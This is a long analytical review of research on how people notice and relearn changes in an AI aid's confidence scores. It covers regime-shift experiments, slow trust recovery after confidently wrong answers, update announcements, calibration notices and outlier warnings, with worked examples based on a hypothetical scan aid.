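Users can see on every call whether they agree with the aid, so they do not have to wait for outcomes. If one case in ten shows the score, the specialist needs about 370 cases to notice the change this way, and the less accurate user needs about 2,260. Relying on outcomes takes about 1,450 cases if users learn one outcome in five, so tracking agreement is faster for the specialist but slower for the less accurate user. The people who could gain most from the aid would be the slowest to find out that it had become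 worse. Comparing only the cases where the user feels confident should help, if confident judgments are in fact more accurate.

This kind of check is less reliable with a new population, because the cases may be unfamiliar to the user as well as to the AI. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) studied how people rely on a model after a covariate shift. According to the summary in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), people relied on the AI more for cases outside the range it had learned from, because they thought their own performance was worse on those cases.

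Those participants did notice that the cases had become harder for them. They apparently did not lower their opinion of the AI by as much, even though an AI is often less accurate on unfamiliar cases too.

Relying more on the AI is not always a mistake, though. Suppose the user's accuracy falls from 70% to 55% on the new cases. If the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the user should still follow it, but not if it falls to 50%. A user who considers only how hard they find the cases cannot tell these two situations apart and would rely on the AI more in both.

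Zhang and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and others, who found that people think an AI is more accurate when its mistakes occur on difficult decisions than on easy ones. If a change in population adds errors mainly on difficult decisions, users may hardly revise their opinion of the AI's accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies with an AI's help, but gave them no feedback. The AI was right on 14 of 19 biographies. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its predictions. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy decisions, but this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder. The highlights seem to help people notice errors mainly when they could have answered correctly anyway.

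This fits the finding of Li, Yang and colleagues that people have trouble detecting miscalibration unaided.

### Overreacting and underreacting to signs of change

Psychologists have studied how people detect change in settings simpler than AI systems. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used two bins of coloured balls, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. A computer started by drawing from the mostly red bin, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to the other. After seeing each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

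A blue ball is a sign of change, but its value depends on two features of the system:

- *Diagnosticity* is how different the bins are. If one is 60% red and the other 40%, the ratio is 1.5 and a single ball means little. With 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9 and a single ball means a lot.
- *Transition probability* is the chance of a switch before each draw. The higher it is, the more readily an observer should interpret a blue ball as a sign that the switch has happened.

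Participants knew both values, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the correct one from Bayes' rule. In three experiments, people overreacted most when the signals were noisy and the system was stable, and underreacted most when the signals were precise and the system was unstable. Massey and Wu call the cause *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the balls they see and pay too little attention to the system that produced them.

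*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives an example that shows how answering the same way in different systems can produce both overreaction and underreaction. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the diagnosticity is 1.5 and the chance of a switch is 5%, the correct probability that the computer has switched is 17%. If the diagnosticity is 9 and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is about 97%. (The paper gives 92%, the correct figure for a 10% chance of a switch.) A person who answers 60% both times overreacts in the first system and underreacts in the second.

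Massey and Wu based the idea on a distinction that the psychologists Griffin and Tversky made between the strength of evidence, which is how striking it looks, and its weight, which is how reliable it is. For example, a coin might be biased to land either heads 70% of the time or tails 70% of the time. Four heads in five flips look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the second result is slightly better evidence of a bias towards heads, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters here, and it is three in the first case and four in the second.

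Practice doesn't reliably remove system neglect. In Massey and Wu's original experiments, the values changed after every series of draws, which may have made them hard to learn. Li, Massey and Wu therefore had each of 240 students work with a single system for 20 series of ten draws. After each series, the students found out which bin each ball had come from. Their pattern of overreaction and underreaction weakened only modestly, and their average performance did not improve. They improved significantly in some systems with precise signals but not in others. They learned more where the best way to respond in one series also worked well in the others, and where their first estimates had left more room for improvement.

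Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) found the same pattern in people doing the task in a brain scanner. Their paper has the same main title as the 2005 one, *Detecting Regime Shifts*. The latest version of their paper, from April 2026, includes an assessment by the journal *eLife*, which points out that other habits could produce similar estimates. For example, people might drift towards the average of the values they see during the experiment, or avoid reporting extreme probabilities. These are alternative explanations for a pattern that several experiments have now found.

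### Whether the pattern applies to users of an AI

The scan aid's outcomes are noisy signals in the sense of these experiments. The same measure of evidence allows a direct comparison:

| Signal | Nats per signal after the change |
|---|---|
| "80%" call, accuracy now 70% | 0.028 |
| Ball, diagnosticity 1.5 | 0.081 |
| "80%" call, accuracy now 60% | 0.105 |
| Ball, diagnosticity 3 | 0.549 |
| Ball, diagnosticity 9 | 1.758 |

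The aid's larger drop is only slightly easier to detect than a switch between the two most similar bins, and the smaller drop is harder to detect than any switch in the experiments. The aid is also fairly stable. If it changes about once a year and the user learns 100 outcomes at that score in that time, the chance of a change before any one outcome is about 1%, the lowest value that Wang and colleagues used.

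People overreacted most when signals were noisy and the system was stable. We would therefore expect system neglect to cause false alarms, in which users decide that the aid has changed when it has only had bad luck. Suppose that three "80%" calls in a row are wrong. This multiplies the odds of a drop to 60% accuracy by eight, so an observer who gave the drop a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 7.5%. Even if the aid hasn't changed, almost half of all series of 100 such calls will contain a run of at least three errors. A user who stops trusting the scores after such a run may be giving up an aid that works as well as before.

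The distinction between strength and weight suggests that the same user could also miss a real change. Twelve errors scattered over 30 calls are better evidence of a change than three in a row, multiplying the odds by 23 rather than eight, but they are less striking and users may never notice them. Users might therefore react too much to short runs of errors and too little to a slow accumulation. This is an extrapolation from coins and bins, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who use confidence scores.

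A larger difficulty in applying these experiments to AI users is that participants knew a switch was possible and how likely it was, and had to estimate its probability after every ball. A user of a silently updated AI may never consider that the score's meaning has changed. In Bayes' rule, this amounts to a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Even an observer who initially gives the larger drop only one chance in 10,000 still reaches odds of 20 to 1 in its favor after about 117 outcomes.

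Massey and Wu's system neglect hypothesis predicts only that people will overreact more in noisy, stable systems than in precise, unstable ones, and they note that people might underreact in both. So even if the hypothesis applies to AI users, we could not infer from it whether a typical user would notice a change too early, too late or not at all.

The face-recognition experiment doesn't settle this either. Its participants raised many false alarms, but the model had changed in 56% of comparisons, and they answered "different" in about 59%. They were roughly right about how often the model changed but could not tell in which comparisons it had.

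Outside the laboratory, some users suspect unannounced changes. Mohanty and colleagues mention Reddit discussions about apparent changes in the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and developers complained in 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. Such complaints come only from people who have already thought of an update, so they cannot be used to estimate how many users noticed nothing. Without a record of the model's performance before and after, it is also impossible to tell whether the model changed or users got worse results by chance.

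## How quickly users relearn after a change

Users can relearn what a confidence score means without noticing that the meaning has changed. If they lower their expectation of the AI's accuracy a little after each wrong prediction and raise it a little after each right one, it will move towards the AI's new accuracy. The more weight they give to old outcomes, the more slowly this happens.

### Why past experience can slow relearning

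The scan aid's "80%" calls are now right 60% of the time, but its user still expects 80%. Suppose that this user closes 5% of the gap with each outcome. After n outcomes, on average,

expected accuracy = 60% + 20 points × 0.95^n

The expectation falls below 70% after 14 outcomes.

Another user might give every outcome equal weight, however old it is. If N outcomes came before the change and m have come since, then on average

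expected accuracy = (80% × N + 60% × m) ÷ (N + m)

If this user has seen 200 earlier outcomes, their estimate takes 200 new ones to fall to 70%, because there must be as many new outcomes as old ones. The longer someone has used the aid, the longer relearning takes.

| Expectation reaches | Closing 5% of the gap per outcome | Averaging, 20 earlier outcomes | Averaging, 200 earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
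| 70% | 14 outcomes | 20 | 200 |
| 65% | 28 | 60 | 600 |
| 62% | 45 | 180 | 1,800 |

The 70% row matters most for decisions, because the user is right 70% of the time alone and should stop following the "80%" calls once their expectation drops below that. If the user learns the outcome of one followed call in five, the quick learner follows 70 calls to see 14 outcomes, and the averager follows 1,000 to see 200. Following a call leads to an average of 0.1 fewer right decisions than deciding alone, so the quick learner loses about seven right decisions and the averager about 100. At the caseload assumed earlier, the quick learner needs seven weeks and the averager about two years.

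Quick learning also has a cost. Even if the aid had stayed at 80%, the quick learner's expectation would wander with the luck of recent calls, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 ÷ 1.95 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 6.4 points

The averager's estimate from 200 outcomes would have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points.

A user could also keep the old expectation until the evidence of a change is convincing, then discard the old outcomes and start counting again. The ideal observer described earlier would be convinced after about 29 outcomes if it started with even odds of a change, or 73 if it started with a 1% chance. The expectation would then jump towards 60% instead of moving gradually.

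### How people weigh old and new outcomes

No experiment appears to have measured how quickly users relearn what confidence scores mean after a change. Li and Steyvers's participants learned within 50 trials, but they had no earlier experience with the AI to overcome. The best evidence on how people weigh old outcomes comes from experiments with an automated adviser that showed no confidence scores.

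Strickland (2024) compared eight models of learning on data from three such experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. In these experiments, 240 students each classified 120 or 160 ships with the adviser's help. After each ship, they saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct. The adviser's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight groups. In one of these, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

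One model clearly fitted best for 83% of participants. The table gives the shares among those participants, which varied widely between groups.

| Pattern | What the person does | Share, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from prediction errors, at one or two speeds | Closes part of the gap after each outcome | 26–61% |
| Sampling from memory | Goes by one remembered outcome, usually a recent one, or by the long-run average | 0–43% |
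| Counting afresh | Keeps the estimate until it looks wrong, then goes by outcomes since the suspected change | 4–37% |
| Averaging everything | Gives all outcomes equal weight | 0–9% |
| No updating | Gives roughly the same estimate throughout | 4–47% |

Very few people averaged all past outcomes. Even in the group whose adviser stayed at 75% throughout, averaging was the best model for only 4% of clearly classified participants, or about one person. People seem to favour recent outcomes even when nothing has changed. That should protect experienced users from the two-year delay in the example, unless they belong to the sizeable minority who hardly update at all. The share of non-updaters was highest, at 47%, when the adviser's reliability dropped temporarily, and only from 90% to 70%. That drop, as large as the scan aid's, may have seemed too small to bother with.

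In the model that fitted best overall, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate. After each outcome, they correct each estimate by a fixed share of its prediction error, called the learning rate. They normally report the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In the group that alternated between 95% and 55%, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average threshold for switching was 30 points.

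These values produce an odd mixture of overreaction and inertia. The table follows a person whose estimates both start at 80%.

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 78% | 52% | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 34% | 34% |
| Right | 76% | 57% | 76% |

After two errors in a row, the user's reported expectation drops sharply, and a single right answer restores most of it. By then, the slow estimate has moved only four points. Someone observing the user just after the second error would conclude that they had relearned too much, when they had barely begun to relearn.

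Lasting relearning therefore depends mainly on the slow rate, which averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in the eight groups. At those rates, a user of the scan aid would need 17 to 69 outcomes for the slow estimate to fall from 80% to 70%. If the user learns one outcome per 50 cases, that takes roughly two to eight months. The estimate is rough because the rates come from people learning an adviser's overall reliability in a single session, with feedback after every answer. People who have used a stable AI for a year might weigh old outcomes more heavily than students whose adviser kept changing.

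The way researchers ask for an estimate can also affect how much people appear to learn. Hutchinson and colleagues reset the slider to 50% before each answer. According to Strickland, a slider that starts at the person's last answer seems to discourage small changes and may produce occasional large jumps.

Other data suggest that some people's expectations hardly move. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to participants' estimates of an AI's accuracy over ten trials. A "no change" model best described 35.5% of the series they could classify. But when they simulated people who never changed their estimates, the fitting procedure correctly classified only 60% of them, so the labels are rough.

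Participants changed about 37% of their estimates on each of the first three trials, and between 29% and 33% on later ones. The decline could mean that expectations become harder to change with experience, but people may also have tired of moving the slider. Estimates were more likely to change after a bigger surprise, so a user who expects 80% accuracy should be more likely to change their estimate after an error than after a success.

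### Lingering distrust after a brief lapse

Several experiments have tested how people recover after an AI fails for a while and then returns to normal. The most relevant, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system that showed confidence scores. The questions were invented and lacked key information, so participants could not know the answers and had to rely on the scores. For each question, they bet up to ten cents on whether the system was right, then learned the outcome and won or lost their stake.

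The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only these normal answers. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal answers.

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, every normal answer above 55% confidence was right, and every one below 45% was wrong. They call these answers calibrated, which is true only in the sense that high confidence went with right answers. By the usual definition, the expected calibration error for these ranges is about 0.27. Participants mainly had to learn a cut-off, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

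After the five confidently wrong answers, participants bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the group that saw none. Their decisions were correct 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group. In an analysis of each person's bets before and after the wrong answers, the drop was 1.4 cents. The researchers conclude that even a few such answers damage trust and performance, "with very slow recovery".

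They also varied the number of confidently wrong answers from one to nine, with about 30 people in most groups. Their results allow a closer look at the recovery:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, to trial 40 | Average bet, after trial 40 | Correct decisions, to trial 40 | Correct decisions, after trial 40 | Earnings per trial after the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
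| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The bets support the claim that recovery is slow. After five bad answers, people bet 1.2 cents less than the undisturbed group up to trial 40 and 1.5 cents less afterwards. They had largely relearned which answers were right, even though they still bet less. The gap in correct decisions shrank from 20 points to eight after nine bad answers, and from six to two after five.

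The paper's text reports 89% and 78% correct decisions, but its table gives 92% and 86–90% for what appear to be the same two groups. If the earlier period includes the bad answers themselves, as its label suggests, part of the rebound is automatic once those answers stop, and people may have had less to relearn than the table implies. Nine trials on which most people were fooled would lower accuracy over the first 40 by nearly 20 points, about as much as the table shows.

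The bets also measure expected accuracy only indirectly. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who thought a decision was more likely right than wrong would earn the most, on average, by betting the full ten cents. A smaller bet therefore reflects caution as well as doubt.

Some lasting caution was also reasonable. By the end of the session, a participant who had seen five bad answers had also seen about 14 normal ones with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. Answers with that much confidence had therefore been right about 74% of the time, compared with 100% in the undisturbed group, and nobody had told participants that the lapse was over. But just after the lapse, they had been right only about 34% of the time. Even someone who averaged all the outcomes should have become much more confident in these answers by the end, yet the bets hardly rose. The slow recovery therefore seems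 to come from wariness that more good outcomes did little to reduce.

In another group, the five unusual answers were underconfident, meaning they were right but had a confidence of only 10% to 40%. Participants then bet less than the undisturbed group, but the drop was much smaller than after confidently wrong answers. Their earnings suffered almost as much, however, so bets alone would understate the harm. They earned 4.2 cents per trial afterwards, compared with 4.0 after confidently wrong answers and 5.2 with no lapse.

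The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the system gave confidently wrong answers to only one type of question, either trivia or mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, even though answers to the other type had not gotten worse.

Such spillover could mislead the scan aid's user. The fall in the base rate made "absent" calls at 80% confidence more accurate, so a user who extends some of their new distrust of "present" calls to "absent" ones would trust the "absent" calls less when they should trust them more. They would then have to unlearn that distrust as well as their original reading of the score.

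In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, the system's scores regained their old meaning after a few trials, so the distrust that participants had learned during the lapse was out of date. After a permanent change, each new outcome confirms the new meaning, whereas these participants saw evidence for one meaning, then another, then the first again. They also saw the outcome of every answer, however little they had bet. A real user who stops consulting an AI may see no further outcomes and so have no chance to regain trust.

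Trust recovered faster in a driving simulator. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 drivers in an automated car that let them watch videos on the motorway. On one 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. The drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the road.

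Among drivers with early failures, trust immediately fell by an average of 31%. It was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended and recovered fully before the end of the drive. Drivers watched the road more during the failures and went back to their videos soon afterwards. Their behaviour recovered faster than their stated trust. This was the reverse of the betting experiment, in which decisions about the answers recovered but stakes stayed low.

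Drivers could see when the car had stopped swerving, and every second of steady driving after that was evidence that it was working. A user of confidence scores gets one outcome at a time and cannot see whether a run of confident errors has ended. The drivers regained trust quickly, but someone using a score could therefore probably not regain trust in it any faster than they did.

The timing of the failures also gives some evidence about how people weigh past experience. The first failure came after about two minutes of driving in the early group and about ten in the late group. If drivers weighed all their experience equally, the late group's trust should have fallen less, because they had more good experience before the failure. Trust fell by 35% in the late group and 31% in the early group, which was not a reliable difference. This is consistent with people giving more weight to recent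 events, but with 20 drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the drivers had also completed two earlier drives, although the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

### A permanent change in which cases the AI gets wrong

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2019), participants worked with an AI for 150 rounds and learned to tell from visible features of each case when it was likely to be wrong. At round 75, a permanent update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The more accurate AI lowered the joint score of person and AI if it made errors where people had learned to trust it. A graph in Microsoft's article about this research, *Creating better AI partners*, shows the decline after the update.

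A better AI can lower the joint score of user and AI, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the old AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20 that share a visible feature. A user who is right 70% of the time alone follows the AI on the 80 and handles the 20 without it, which gives 80 + 14 = 94 right answers. The new AI gets 15 of those 20 cases right but gets 10 of the other 80 wrong.

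| What the user does after the update | Right answers per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old habit | 70 + 14 = 84 |
| Follows the AI everywhere | 85 |
| Learns to recognize the ten new errors and handles those cases alone | 70 + 7 + 15 = 92 |

The update adds five right answers to the AI's own total but removes ten from the total the user and AI reach together. Relearning can recover eight of those ten, but only if the new errors share a visible feature. If they look like any other case, giving up the old habit gains the user just one right answer, so the speed of relearning matters little.

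Low confidence scores from the new AI on the ten cases could provide the missing clue. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment learned from features, not scores, so the experiment does not show how quickly people would relearn what a score means. It does show that 75 rounds were enough for people to form habits that an update could make harmful. A participant who averaged all rounds equally would have needed all 75 remaining rounds to give the old and new versions equal weight.

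Relearning is similarly complicated when an update changes the accuracy of different scores in different directions. In the earlier example, the updated AI became more accurate at a reported 60% and less accurate at a reported 90%. Users who generalize from one score to another, as in Li and Steyvers's model, would at first trust the improved "60%" answers somewhat less because the "90%" answers had become worse. They would relearn faster after a base-rate shift, which affects all the "present" scores in the same direction.

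### Trust and performance when reliability keeps changing

Participants in three experiments used an aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange. The aid's reliability changed over 300 trials, either in steps or continuously, rising from 50% (chance) to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. None of the experiments displayed confidence scores.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes the earliest of the three studies, by Rittenberg and colleagues, and reports a second. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) reports the third, which added feedback after every trial.

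| Experiment | Feedback on each trial | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) | No | Fell in both groups | Performance followed reliability |
| Holland and colleagues | No | No significant change in either group | Dependence moved in opposite directions in the two groups, and performance followed reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | No significant change, but higher throughout in the group that started at 100% | Performance followed reliability |

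The lack of feedback could explain why trust did not change with reliability in the first two experiments, but not in the third, where the 80 participants saw the right answer 300 times and the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

Trust would have changed under either learning pattern. In the group whose aid got worse, a person who averaged everything would have ended up expecting 75% accuracy, down from 100%, while a person who closed 5% of the gap each time would have ended up expecting about 51%. In the group whose aid improved, expectations would have risen from 50% to 75% with averaging and to 99% with the 5% adjustments.

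The lasting difference between the two groups suggests that first impressions persist. But the published test appears to count each person's blocks of trials as separate observations, so the difference is less certain than its very small p-value implies.

The question participants answered may be part of the explanation. They rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system", not how often they thought the aid was right. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next answer would be correct, and those estimates did move towards the adviser's true reliability, though with a lag. A person might well lower that estimate from 90% to 60% and still agree just as strongly that they can trust the system.

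The performance results seem to show that people adjusted even though their stated trust did not. But performance would have followed reliability even if nobody had adjusted. Suppose that a person is right with probability a when working alone, and the aid is right with probability r. When they disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer a fixed share d of the time. If their errors are unrelated and the person cannot tell which disagreements to concede, then

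final accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × r

With a = 70% and d = 50%, final accuracy is 60% when the aid's reliability is 50%, and 85% when it is 100%. Accuracy rises even though the person has learned nothing, because the advice they accept half the time has improved. Someone who adjusted perfectly would ignore the aid at 50% reliability and always follow it at 100%, giving final accuracies of 70% and 100%.

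Holland and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers defined dependence as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Among the 80 people in the analysis, dependence rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials when the aid was improving and fell by about three when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Over the whole experiment, these trends add up to a rise of about 10 points and a fall of about 15, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

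Participants got no feedback, so they could have learned about the aid only from how often it agreed with them. For a person who is right 70% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 70% as the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Participants may have noticed such changes in agreement, but their dependence on the aid could also have changed without any learning.

Suppose a person is sure of half their answers, which are right 90% of the time, and unsure of the other half, which are right 50% of the time. They switch to the aid's answer whenever it disagrees with one they are unsure of, and never otherwise. An aid that is right half the time disagrees equally often with both kinds of answer, so the person switches in 50% of disagreements. A perfect aid disagrees only when the person is wrong. In 100 trials, that happens on 25 unsure answers and five sure ones, so the person switches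 in 83% of disagreements.

An unchanged habit would therefore look like a large increase in dependence. The experiment found much smaller changes, so it gives little reason to think that people had revised their view of the aid. A better test would compare disagreements in which the person was equally sure.

Holland and Neyedli did not measure dependence. They found that performance was more closely tied to reliability in the group that started with a perfect aid, and they interpret this as complacency, in which people follow the aid too readily after a good start. In the formula, the effect of reliability on performance equals d, so a closer tie fits greater dependence. The closer tie could also arise if people followed the aid when it was nearly perfect and gave up on it later. Accuracy in the last block, when the aid was right half the time, could help distinguish these explanations. People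 who had stopped following the aid should have been about as accurate as they were alone, and people still following it should have been less accurate.

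## Signals that prompt users to relearn

Relearning from outcomes can take months. A developer or employer could shorten that time with a signal, such as a notice or a warning on certain cases. How much the signal helps depends on the information it gives users.

| What the signal reveals | Example for the scan aid | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Something has changed | "This aid was updated on Monday" | Whether the scores now mean more, less or the same |
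| Which way the scores err | "This aid is overconfident" | How far to discount each score |
| Which cases are affected | "This scan is unlike those the aid was built on" | How far to discount the aid on such cases |
| The user's recent choices look mistaken | "Following this call may be unwise" | Why, and which other calls to stop following |
| How often a score is right now | "60 of the last 100 positive calls at 80% were right" | Whether that beats working alone |

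Only the last of these signals gives users a new mapping. Researchers have tested each kind, but apparently never on users with an outdated mapping.

### Update announcements and demonstrations

Mohanty and colleagues point out that guidelines for human-AI interaction recommend notifying users when a model's capabilities change. But testing a model thoroughly in every specialized use is often impractical, so a developer may have little to announce beyond the update itself.

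*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared a bare announcement of an update with three kinds of demonstration. The 280 participants trained a simulated agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected its moves. A program then picked the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections and offered it as an update.

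The updates did not always help. In the group that received only announcements, updates took effect automatically and improved the agent's average score across 18 test boards in 65% of comparisons. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just given corrections on, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

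When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that updates could do harm. When the update had improved the agent, the two groups did almost equally well.

The choice of demonstration therefore changed participants' decisions, but they were about equally satisfied with all three. They thought the familiar board showed the effect of their corrections best. A developer who chose a demonstration by its ratings could easily pick the one that leads people to accept harmful updates.

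At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, but the gap was statistically significant only when compared with the random-board group.

The announcement-only group ended up with the weakest agents, which scored 8.1 on average, compared with 9.8 in the largest-difference group. But these participants could not reject an update, and every update was announced, so the experiment does not show how an announcement alone affects people's decisions. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and others in which merely notifying users of an update helped restore trust after failures. If a notice alone can do that, it may restore trust even when the update has fixed nothing.

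Demonstrations may work less well for confidence scores. A game on one board shows which agent did better there, but a single wrong "80%" call could come from either a well-calibrated or an overconfident scan aid. Users would have to see dozens of calls with known outcomes, and a count of the correct ones would be easier to read. The researchers also needed both agents' scores on every board to find the most revealing one. A developer who has not noticed a loss of calibration would not know which cases to show.

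### Notices that scores are too high or too low

In their study of city photographs, Li and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from knowing whether the AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. The AI was equally accurate in every group, but its confidence differed between groups. The two experiments each had 126 participants, who did ten practice tasks, answered a survey and then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

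In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on the practice tasks either. In the second, they first read a statement that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a numerical example. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. After each practice task, they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

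The survey asked participants which of the three descriptions fitted the AI. Without the notice and feedback, 12 of 42 people recognized the underconfident AI and 11 of 42 the overconfident one, fewer than the 14 expected from guessing. Most believed that the scores were accurate. With the notice and feedback, 32 and 31 of 42 answered correctly, respectively. Most of this improvement probably came from the notice, because ten outcomes are weak evidence of a ten-point gap. About a quarter of these participants still contradicted what they had read ten tasks earlier.

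| AI's average confidence | Notice and feedback | Average trust in the AI's predictions | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 5.0 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | Yes | 4.4 | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No | 5.2 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% | Yes | 5.0 | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | No | 5.2 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | Yes | 4.4 | 46% | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the notice and feedback changed participants' ratings and led them to adopt far less of its advice. The study's measure of misuse (adopting wrong advice) fell from 41% to 32%, but its measure of disuse (rejecting right advice) rose from 73% to 80%. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy did not change reliably.

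With the underconfident AI, the notice significantly changed only participants' ratings. It meant that the AI was right more often than its scores suggested, but participants who received it trusted the AI's predictions less than participants without the notice did, and they followed barely more of its advice.

The notice and the feedback always came together, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

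### Why awareness can lead to under-reliance

The overconfident AI's scores were ten points too high on average. Participants could have subtracted ten points from each score and had roughly the same information as users of the calibrated AI. But they adopted only 46% of the overconfident AI's advice, about the same as with the underconfident AI, compared with 59% for the calibrated AI. They seem to have taken bad calibration as a sign of low accuracy, although all three AIs were right equally often.

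The survey supports this explanation, because people who trusted the AI's confidence scores less also tended to trust its predictions less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, who can seem arrogant when overconfident and unskilled when hesitant.

The wording of the notice may also have encouraged people to overcorrect. Its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an "80%" score would have expected 60% accuracy. People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right, so that participant would have had reason to reject the advice. But the example cannot explain the whole pattern, because the notice about underconfidence described an equally large gap in the other direction and adoption barely rose.

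A true warning can make decisions worse if users don't know how large the error is. Suppose the scan aid's "80%" positive calls were now right 75% of the time. The aid would be overconfident, but following those calls would still be better than relying on the user's own judgment, which is right 70% of the time. A user who stopped following the calls because of the warning would get five fewer right answers in every 100 than one who heard nothing and kept following them.

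In the main example, those calls are right only 60% of the time, so the same reaction would help. But a user who stopped using the aid altogether would also lose the "90%" calls. Users can't tell from the word "overconfident" that those are still worth following.

Clear accuracy figures may not be enough to change how people rely on an AI. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make an AI's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the AI or their joint performance with it.

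### Warnings on unusual cases

A more targeted signal marks the cases on which an AI is likely to do badly. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements*, with tasks where people adjust an AI's numerical predictions. The ideal adjustment is larger for outliers (cases unlike the AI's training data) than for typical cases.

People who saw both typical cases and outliers adjusted too similarly for the two. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one kind. This suggests that people can learn one adjustment fairly well but have trouble switching between two.

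In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the average distance between people's final predictions and the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement on typical cases reduced it by 28%, and both signals together reduced it by 49%. If the results of the two experiments are comparable, people who got both signals were still 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case.

This method works only if the affected cases look unusual. After a hospital installs a new scanner, software could compare each image with the training data and flag those that differ. After a pure base-rate shift, though, every scan resembles the training data, so the software would give no warnings. Endorsements would do harm, because they would mark the "80%" positive calls as typical and therefore safe when only 60% of them were right.

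### Cues after repeated over-reliance

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested cues that appeared only when a person's recent choices looked mistaken. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the road image themselves. They were told that manual inspection had an average success rate of 75% and that automatic inspection was highly reliable but dependent on the weather.

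For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm started, the picture darkened and the reliability of automatic inspection fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability, so participants could see the drop. They were never told the correct answers, but they saw each automatic result beside the road image for three seconds and could judge it for themselves.

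The detection rule has four steps:

1. Infer the user's belief from the choice. A person who picks automatic inspection presumably thinks that the drone is more likely to be right than they are.
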